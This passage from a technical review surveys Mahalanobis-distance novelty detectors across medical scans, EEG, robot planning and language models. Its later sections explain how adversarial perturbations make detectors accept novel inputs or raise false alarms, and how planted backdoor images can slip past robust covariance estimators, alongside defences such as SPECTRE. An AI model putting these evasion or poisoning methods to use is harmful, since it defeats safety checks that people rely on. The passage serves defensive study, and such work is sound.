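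To test real novelty, they marked pacemakers and other devices by hand in half of the frontal scans. They trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs from scans without devices, then used scans with pacemakers as the novel inputs. They also trained networks only on men's scans and treated women's scans as novel. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five splits of the data.

| Score | ResNet, pacemakers | ResNet, women | VGG-16, pacemakers | VGG-16, women |
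|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4% | 57.0% | 58.3% | 56.6% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 57.1% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| Mahalanobis, sum of all layers | 64.5% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Sum without the penultimate layer | 71.4% | 70.3% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% | 76.4% | 76.3% |

The layer usually chosen performs worst in the table. Leaving it out of the sum raised the ResNet's AUROC by six or seven points, perhaps because its distances are much larger than the other layers' and dominate the sum. But Anthony and Kamnitsas could find the best single layer only by trying every layer on the novel scans, and in the ResNet the best layer was different for each test.

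Their alternative divides the network into four stretches and builds one detector from each. They standardise each layer's score by its mean and standard deviation on the training images, then add up the scores within each stretch. When they used only the layers after ReLU units, the best stretch of the ResNet reached 76.2% on pacemakers and 71.8% on women's scans, about the same as the best single layer. Users still have to know which stretch to use, but choosing among four stretches is easier than choosing among dozens of layers.

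### Whether learned layer weights transfer

The 2018 detector learned its layer weights from examples of novel inputs. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) examined how much such weights depend on the examples. They fitted weights for the four blocks of a ResNet on one set of novel images and tested them on other sets. Early blocks got most of the weight for some tissue slides, middle blocks for endoscopic video, and later blocks for ImageNet. Even when ImageNet was always the familiar data, the weights differed depending on whether the novel images used for calibration came from SSB-Hard or NINCO.

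They also compared 23 detectors on photographs, medical images and industrial inspection images. These are some of the average AUROCs. PRISM is their own method.

| Score | Photographs | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8% | 83.5% | 95.3% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 87.2% | 84.1% | 96.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 86.5% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
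| Mahalanobis, learned layer weights | 74.8% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

Learned weights gave the best medical result, but on ImageNet alone they reached only 54.4%, against 89.8% for the plain score. Putting all the weight on the last layer should have come close to the plain score's result, so fitting the weights to the calibration images evidently produced poor ones. Zhang and colleagues had measured a far lower figure for the plain score on ImageNet, also with a ResNet, so the averages depend a good deal on the particular network and novel sets.

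Outside photography, the plain score beats softmax confidence by a wide margin, which fits the idea that it picks up differences the classifier ignores. For example, a change of equipment or tissue preparation can alter an image without making it look like a different class. The relative score discards the directions that do not separate the classes, which would explain why it does much worse on medical images.

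PRISM avoids layer weights by combining the features before fitting anything. It scales each layer's feature vector to length one, joins the vectors end to end, and uses principal component analysis to keep 512 directions. If $u$ is the part of the joined vector in those directions and $r$ is the remainder, the novelty score is

$$\Big[\min_c\,(u-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(u-\hat\mu_c)\Big]\cdot\|r\|^2$$

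Krumpl and colleagues compute every quantity from familiar images. In an ablation that left out the CIFAR sets, the Mahalanobis part alone averaged 92.2%, the remainder alone 88.6%, and their product 93.5%. The remainder alone did better than the product on medical images, so the best combination still depends on the data. But they used the same settings everywhere, and changing the number of directions from 128 to 768 moved the average by less than half a point. This method is a safer choice than learned weights for people who have no examples of the novel inputs they will face.

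### Brain recordings and scores below chance

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) used two hospital collections to train one network to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones and another to diagnose dementia and milder impairment. They then distorted test recordings to mimic accidents in clinics, such as a wrong filter setting or electrodes connected in the wrong order. They fitted Gaussians with a shared covariance to the features from each network's penultimate layer.

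The table gives AUROCs for one severe version of each distortion, with the normality network first and the dementia network second. SITN (signal in the noise) uses a separate generative network that learns to turn Gaussian noise into EEG recordings. SITN runs this network backwards to turn a recording into noise, and flags the recording if that noise does not look Gaussian.

| Distortion | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | SITN |
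|---|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrode | 51.7% / 28.1% | 85.1% / 92.5% | 99.8% / 99.7% |
| All channels shuffled | 52.6% / 40.8% | 77.5% / 79.9% | 94.2% / 96.8% |
| Wrong sampling rate | 38.3% / 47.0% | 65.4% / 64.0% | 98.9% / 99.2% |
| Fast activity removed | 51.1% / 55.7% | 54.1% / 51.9% | 99.0% / 99.4% |
| Slow activity removed | 44.6% / 51.8% | 28.5% / 15.3% | 87.2% / 89.9% |

The Mahalanobis score beat the other classifier-based scores at detecting recordings with the wrong reference, channel order or sampling rate. On recordings whose slow activity had been removed by a high-pass filter, its AUROC was 15.3%, well below the 50% expected by chance. The score separated filtered from intact recordings quite well but in the wrong order, so the filtered ones looked more familiar. Stronger filtering made this worse.

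Reversing the score would turn 15.3% into 84.7%, but it would also turn the 92.5% for a different reference electrode into 7.5%, and nobody knows beforehand which fault will occur. Bomatter and Gouk do not explain the failure. Perhaps removing slow waves weakens the signal and produces features close to a class mean, as images of a single colour do in some image networks. If so, a detector that also flagged inputs unusually close to a mean might catch this fault. Bomatter and Gouk tried such a two-sided score on the generative network but not on the Gaussian fit.

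SITN outperformed the Mahalanobis score on every distortion at every severity. But it requires training a second network, which took a million steps here compared with 50,000 for the classifier, so it lacks the main convenience of the Gaussian fit. The extra training may be worthwhile in a clinic.

### Robots that plan movements

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and plans a short sequence of robot movements. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, used its last-layer features to predict when a robot was about to fail at a task. There are no classes here, but the network computes a separate feature vector for each movement in the plan. They therefore fit one Gaussian to each position in the sequence, using the data on which the network was fine-tuned. If $f_s$ is the vector for position $s$, the score is

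$$\max_s\,(f_s-\hat\mu_s)^\top(\hat\Sigma_s+\lambda I)^{-1}(f_s-\hat\mu_s)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the covariance invertible. A classifier's detector takes the minimum over classes because a familiar input only has to resemble one of them. A plan has to look normal at every position, so this detector takes the maximum. Using one Gaussian for all positions worked less well.

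These networks produce a plan by refining random noise, which would add random variation to the features. Seligmann and colleagues avoid this variation by feeding the network the same noise vector every time they compute the score. They pair the score with a second detector that compares each new plan with the overlapping part of the previous one, since a failing robot often keeps changing its plan. The combined detector raises an alarm if either one does.

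They tested two networks on six tasks with real robots, such as stacking blocks, and on a large simulated benchmark. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over tasks. Random guessing would score the share of attempts that fail, which differs between columns, so scores can't be compared across columns.

| Detector | X-VLA, real | π0.5, real | X-VLA, simulated | π0.5, simulated |
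|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Plan consistency | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Either | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Seligmann and colleagues recommend the combination because it was among the best methods on nearly every task, but plan consistency alone has the higher average in all four columns. The Gaussian fit helps mainly by detecting failures earlier and by catching robots that steadily repeat the same useless movement. It adds at most 3 milliseconds to each planning step. It can't catch a robot that doesn't follow its instructions if its features and movements look normal.

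In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) fitted Gaussians to the internal states of networks that predict the next video frame for a robot that reads gauges in industrial buildings. The Mahalanobis score caught all 53 novel videos, which had glare, shadows or blur, but this result is suspiciously good. They warn that the score overfits the calibration videos and may flag valid readings that merely look different. The figures for the 45 successful test videos are another reason for caution, because the score reportedly recognised exactly 90% of them at one threshold and exactly 95% at another, and neither is a whole number of videos. They preferred to use the error in predicting the next internal state, which classified about 91% of each group correctly.

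### Summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted the method to language models that turn one text into another. They averaged the last hidden states over all the words of a text and, instead of fitting one Gaussian per class, fitted one to the training inputs and another to the correct outputs. They then subtracted the distance to a background Gaussian from the distance to each of these two. Because there were no classes to merge into a background, they fitted it to a broad sample of web text.

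One model was trained to summarise BBC news articles. The table shows how well each score detected text from other sources. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own output.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| Mahalanobis, inputs | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
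| Relative Mahalanobis, inputs | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, outputs | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Logistic regression, inputs | 99.7% | 95.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The model assigned higher probability to its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than to its summaries of BBC articles, although it sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The Gaussians were much better at detecting novel articles, and a logistic regression trained to separate the BBC articles from the web text was better still on CNN and Daily Mail. The web text gave both methods some help, since a broad sample of the web probably contains news much like CNN's.

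In translation from English to French, the relative score on inputs detected most unfamiliar sources but had an AUROC of 38.9% on legal text. This failure did little harm because the model translated legal text well. Legal text also shared more of its individual words with the training data than any other source did.

Ren and colleagues also studied when a model should withhold its output. They had people rate 400 summaries and measured how well each score's ranking agreed with the ratings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On BBC articles alone, perplexity reached 0.256 and the relative score on outputs only 0.053. With all sources mixed together, the relative score reached 0.385 and perplexity 0.300, and adding the two rankings gave 0.415. The Gaussians can be used to detect articles from an unfamiliar source, but they barely help predict which familiar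 articles the model will summarise badly.

A single Gaussian may also describe such data poorly. *Rainproof* (2022) found several separate clusters in a translation model's hidden states. With a classifier, the detector would fit a separate Gaussian to each class.

### Wrong answers from language models

Later researchers computed Mahalanobis distances from the hidden states of question-answering language models, using different substitutes for the classifier's classes. *LPDS* (2026), which studies how robust models are to changes in a problem, fits a Gaussian to the model's responses to the variants it answered correctly. *LatentAudit* (2026) looks for unsupported answers by measuring the distance from an answer to the documents the model should have based it on.

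Mahalanobis scores did poorly in the broadest comparison. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 46 scores detect hallucinations, which are statements that a language model makes without support. The tests covered three models and four tasks, including factual questions and summaries of supplied documents. Both the plain and the relative Mahalanobis score were among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and a robust density estimate was among the five worst in 7. The probability of the whole answer, which needs no fitting, was one of the better scores on average.

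Agnimo and colleagues suggest that the distance measures how typical an answer is, and that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual because it comes from the same model as a correct one. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty had a similar weakness when Postels and colleagues used it to find misclassified images. The Gaussians might have done better with more data, since each fit used only 1,000 examples and a hidden state in the smaller models has 4,096 numbers. The ranking could also differ for current models, because the ones tested date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters.

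Even a better use of hidden states might not help much. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong detector from a language model's outputs. Adding the hidden states raised its AUROC by about 0.4 points on open-ended questions and 3.9 points on multiple-choice ones.

### Setting a threshold without examples of novelty

Familiar data are enough to control false alarms. Conformal prediction, which both robot detectors use, takes the scores of $n$ familiar examples kept out of training and sets the threshold at the $k$-th smallest, with

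$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new familiar example then exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided it comes from the same source. Bomatter and Gouk calibrated SITN in a similar spirit, aiming to reject 1% of ordinary recordings, and it rejected 1.5%. When they mixed in an equal number of recordings with the wrong sampling rate, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.5%, and rejecting the flagged recordings restored it to 80.7%.

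This procedure does not limit how many novel inputs go undetected. Using the prediction error as the score, Ho and colleagues detected 91% of their novel videos with the threshold at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, 77% at the 95th percentile, and none at the highest calibration score. They could not have known how steep this drop would be without novel videos.

Running several detectors at different depths, as Anthony and Kamnitsas propose, makes the thresholds harder to set. If an input is flagged whenever any of four detectors flags it, and each wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, together they may flag up to 20%. Guaranteeing a total of at most 5% means allowing each detector only 1.25%, which makes each one miss more novel inputs. Anthony and Kamnitsas searched for the best four thresholds and reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on familiar and novel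 scans) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a weighted sum of layers. But they searched using scans with pacemakers and scans of women, the same kinds of novelty they were testing.

The guarantee on false alarms also no longer holds when the familiar data change. Ho and colleagues mention that the robot's surroundings, the operators' behavior or the condition of the hardware may change. Whoever runs such a detector therefore has to keep collecting ordinary examples and recalibrating it.

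## Whether the detector withstands inputs made to deceive it

Some people deliberately alter inputs, for example to get a forbidden picture past a filter. A detector based on fitted Gaussians might catch images altered to fool only the classifier but miss images altered to fool the detector as well. Whether it copes with tampered training data is a separate question.

### Images altered to fool the classifier

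Lee and colleagues tested their 2018 detector on four kinds of adversarial image. FGSM changes every pixel once by a fixed amount, and BIM repeats this in smaller steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and the Carlini-Wagner attack trades off the size of the change against its success. The best earlier detector used local intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many directions the data vary in around a point. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

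| Attack | Local dimension | Gaussian fit | Gaussian fit, tuned only on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.69% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| BIM | 96.28% | 99.57% | 98.91% |
| DeepFool | 88.51% | 91.57% | 78.06% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 82.23% | 95.84% | 93.90% |

Across two networks and three datasets, the Gaussian fit had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 tests when tuned on the attack it was tested on, and in 17 of 18 when tuned only on FGSM. DeepFool is probably the hardest to detect because it stops just past the decision boundary.

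These attacks are designed only to change the classifier's answer. In the two-dimensional example, an attack moves an image from the first class to the second by pushing its horizontal coordinate past 2. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector has no reason to keep the vertical coordinate at 0, and shifting it by 1 adds 25 to the Mahalanobis score. The detector may be catching such side effects, which a better-informed attacker would avoid.

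Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, compared attacks on the classifier with attacks on the detector, using a defended network with a different novelty score. The detector's AUROC was 81.3% when they altered familiar images to fool the classifier and 54.4% when they altered them to fool the detector.

### Images altered to fool the detector

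Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked the kind of fine-tuned Vision Transformer that had made the plain score popular again. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the novel ones from CIFAR-10. Fort altered 128 novel images to make the detector score them as familiar, changing no colour value by more than 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale.

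| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% |

By the first two scores, the altered novel images generally looked more familiar than real familiar images. For example, altering an image of an aeroplane lowered its Mahalanobis score from about 2,800 to about 600, below the score of about 1,000 for a typical familiar image.

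Fort recommends the relative score as an easy partial fix, but its advantage depended on the test. With house numbers as the novel images, the same size of change reduced the plain score's AUROC to 34.5% and the relative score's to 43.2%. The network enlarges each CIFAR image from 32 to 384 pixels a side, so an attacker who can alter the enlarged version has 144 times as many pixels to change. When Fort altered only the original pixels, the plain score kept an AUROC of 93.1% and the relative score 90.1%.

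Larger changes overcome that protection. Azizmalayeri and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255, which they judged too small to alter what an image shows. They used a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROC over eight novel sets.

| Score | Unaltered | Novel images altered | Familiar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 97.5% | 17.2% | 44.8% | 0.2% |
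| Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 49.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.1% | 44.6% | 42.7% | 2.5% |

The plain score performed best of the three on unaltered images but worst when familiar images were altered. Such attacks cause false alarms, which could lead people to switch the detector off.

### Why the score inherits the network's weakness

Training a network requires calculating how its output responds to small changes, so the network has to be differentiable. The Gaussian fit adds only a quadratic function of the features, which is also differentiable. The calculation that finds which pixels a classifier is most sensitive to therefore works equally well for the Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues' detector uses this calculation to nudge each image toward its nearest class. Because an image has thousands of pixels, tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large change in the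 score if they all push it the same way.

The covariance can make this worse. In the two-dimensional example, moving $(0,1)$ down by 0.52, along the low-variance direction, lowers its score from 25 to 5.8, just under the threshold of 5.99. The point $(10,0)$ has to move 3.6 to get under the threshold. The score is most sensitive to changes along low-variance directions, so a small movement along them can hide a novel input.

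### Attackers with less knowledge

An attacker may know that a system uses a Mahalanobis score without knowing the fitted means and covariance. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested whether keeping these values secret helps, using images changed so much that people can no longer tell what they show, though the classifier still labels them correctly. Five volunteers in a pilot recognised only 8% of the most heavily altered images.

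With an 18-layer ResNet and a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, the Mahalanobis score flagged all of these images and 98% of ordinary adversarial ones. Softmax confidence flagged no images of either kind. But when Borji also used the Mahalanobis score to choose the changes, the detection rate fell to 0%, and the classifier still gave the original answer at least 99% of the time. A second detector, fitted to different data, also flagged none of these new images. Both detectors used the same network, however, so hiding the network might still help.

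The initial success also depended on the network. On a small Vision Transformer, the score caught only 43% to 50% of the attacked images, even when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. One version with separate covariances seemed to resist an attack that was designed to evade the score, but when Borji checked its threshold on held-out images, it flagged 77% of the familiar ones.

There is less evidence on whether changes made to fool one network also fool another. Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered images to fool a Vision Transformer's Mahalanobis score, then tested them on their own detector, which they had trained to resist such changes. Its AUROC fell only from 94.3% to 92.5%, whereas attacks made directly against it reduced the AUROC to 69.3%. Because of that training, the result is only weak evidence about whether such changes transfer between two ordinary networks.

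Combining two networks helps somewhat, even if the attacker knows both. Fort averaged the Mahalanobis scores of two transformers and altered images to fool the average. The AUROC was 68.7%, compared with 56.1% and 54.9% when each network was attacked alone. With the relative Mahalanobis score, it was 78.6%, compared with 69.8% and 68.5%. Without an attack, both ensembles were close to 98%. (The paper lists the drop for the relative-score ensemble as 9.05 points, but its figures give 19.05.)

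### Training against attacks, and guarantees

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images as well as ordinary ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues computed the plain score on a network trained this way on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised the score's AUROC from zero to 36.9% when both familiar and novel images were altered, but lowered it to 78.9% on unaltered images. Their own detector replaces the Gaussians with a second network trained on altered familiar and novel images.

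In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) showed in a two-dimensional demonstration that a network trained only on altered familiar examples learns to resist changes to familiar points but not to novel ones. Their method trains on altered examples of both kinds, and they tried seven novelty scores on the resulting network. The relative Mahalanobis score did worst, with an AUROC of 83.2% on unaltered images and 59.6% when both familiar and novel images were altered. The best score reached 91.1% and 62.7%.

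Such figures depend on how the detector is tested. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also retested Azizmalayeri and colleagues' detector, using different novel sets and omitting the original work's extra training images. When the attack altered both familiar and novel images, the detector averaged about 49% instead of 69.3%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, no method they tested exceeded 50% under that attack.

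An attack may fail only because it was too weak, so some researchers look for proofs that no change to the input up to a given size can deceive the detector. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) gives such guarantees for novel images with almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) provides them by adding a separate network that tells familiar inputs from novel ones. Its design also prevents the classifier from becoming arbitrarily confident far from the training data, which Hein and colleagues had proved can happen with ReLU networks. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a network that removes noise from images, and extends guarantees to standard detectors.

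A guarantee for the Gaussian fit could start from the features. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses random noise to certify the features of a finished network without retraining it. If a certificate limits how far an image's features can move to a distance $r$, the Mahalanobis score obeys

$$\left|\sqrt{M(x')}-\sqrt{M(x)}\right| \le \frac{r}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the fitted Gaussians in any direction. With $r = 0.1$ and a smallest variance of 0.0001, the unsquared distance could still change by 10. For a typical familiar image with 512 features, that distance is about 23, so the guarantee would be weak. Adding a constant to every variance would strengthen it but hide some novel inputs.

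*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) also uses noise, combining the median of an input's noisy scores with a measure of how stable they are. Its main analysis uses a softmax-based score rather than the Gaussian fit.

### Planted training examples

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a few training images that carry a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, and gives them a label of their choice. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but tends to give that label to any image with the mark. RoG's robust estimator, MCD, may not defend against this attack, even though the planted images are wrongly labelled examples. MCD keeps the most compact part of each class, and its theorem assumes that wrong examples are more scattered than correct ones. Planted images may instead have very similar features because they share a mark.

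Suppose a class has 5,000 clean examples and 125 planted ones whose features are all identical to one another. In an ordinary fit with 512 features, the planted examples' squared distance from the class mean is at most 40, however far they lie from the clean examples, which average over 500. RoG's procedure starts from roughly this fit and keeps the nearest examples, so it keeps all the planted ones. Even if the planted examples had half the variance of the clean ones, their squared distances would average only about 300.

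Searching for a better subset would not help, because the exact estimator would also select the planted examples. Including them in a subset of 2,819 reduces the variance in every direction by 4.4%, which over 512 directions divides the determinant by more than ten billion. If the cluster lies ten standard deviations from the clean mean, the added variance in the direction of the cluster multiplies the determinant by only about five.

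Only 2.4% of the examples are planted, so the fitted mean moves a few per cent of the way toward them and ordinary images are hardly affected. But the planted examples now count as unusually typical members of the class. A new image with the mark should have features close to theirs, so the Gaussian classifier would give it the attacker's label and the detector would accept it.

### Robust covariances that find the planted examples

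Other robust estimators test the data along one direction at a time. In this case, along the direction toward the planted cluster, the planted examples lie more than five standard deviations from the mean, even under the distorted fit. A Gaussian sample of 5,000 would almost never contain one value that extreme, let alone 125. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) describes one such method, which removes points that inflate the covariance in some direction.

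In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) used a robust estimator to clean training data. They trained a network on the suspect data, extracted features from a middle layer, and reduced the number of dimensions. They then estimated the mean and covariance of the clean examples' features and rescaled all the features so that clean examples varied equally in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance relies on this same change of coordinates. Finally, they removed the examples that stood out and trained a new network on the rest.

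In a test on CIFAR-10 with 125 planted images, each marked by a single pixel, the backdoor worked 62.7% of the time before any defence was applied. It worked 83.4% of the time after the defence from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which identifies outliers along the direction of greatest variance, because that defence had removed clean images instead. After SPECTRE, the backdoor never worked. The next table shows how many of 125 planted images different versions of the method removed.

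| Mark | No rescaling | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three different pixels | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Two wave patterns | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Corner patch, labels look correct | 1 | 125 | 125 |

The robust covariance was essential in the first three rows but unnecessary in the last. Even with a robust covariance, the plain Mahalanobis distance was not always enough. In a test with 250 planted images, it left 69 of them in the data, while a score that gives more weight to directions with unusually large variance left 30.

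SPECTRE needs an estimate of how many images are planted, because it removes 1.5 times that number. The guarantee for its estimator also assumes that clean features are Gaussian and that there are on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the planted share. Ignoring constants, 50 dimensions and a planted share of 2.5% would require four million examples per class, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000. The theorem therefore doesn't cover SPECTRE's good results, which are experimental.

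Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, later proved that the filtering step works under certain conditions. Clean and planted features must both be Gaussian, and the planted ones must be *less* spread out than the clean ones, the reverse of what the MCD theorem assumes. If $\rho$ is the distance between the two means in units of the clean covariance, it must satisfy

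$$\rho \ge c\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)+\xi}$$

where $\alpha$ is the planted share, $\xi<1$ limits the planted variance relative to the clean variance, and $c$ is a constant. With enough data and a small enough $\alpha$, filtering can then reduce the planted share to the order of $\alpha^3$.

If training never stops, even a few planted examples that escape filtering in each round can gradually teach a network the backdoor. Wang and colleagues found this in networks that many devices keep training together, some of them controlled by an attacker. On CIFAR-10, with the attacker controlling 15% to 45% of devices, the backdoor worked 76% to 91% of the time despite SPECTRE. The researchers reduced this to 1% to 19% by training a second network on filtered data, stopping its training early, and using it to check every image that the main network assigned to the attacker's label.

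*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on training sets compressed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE detected the planted examples in a compressed set of house-number images but could not separate them from clean ones in CIFAR-10.
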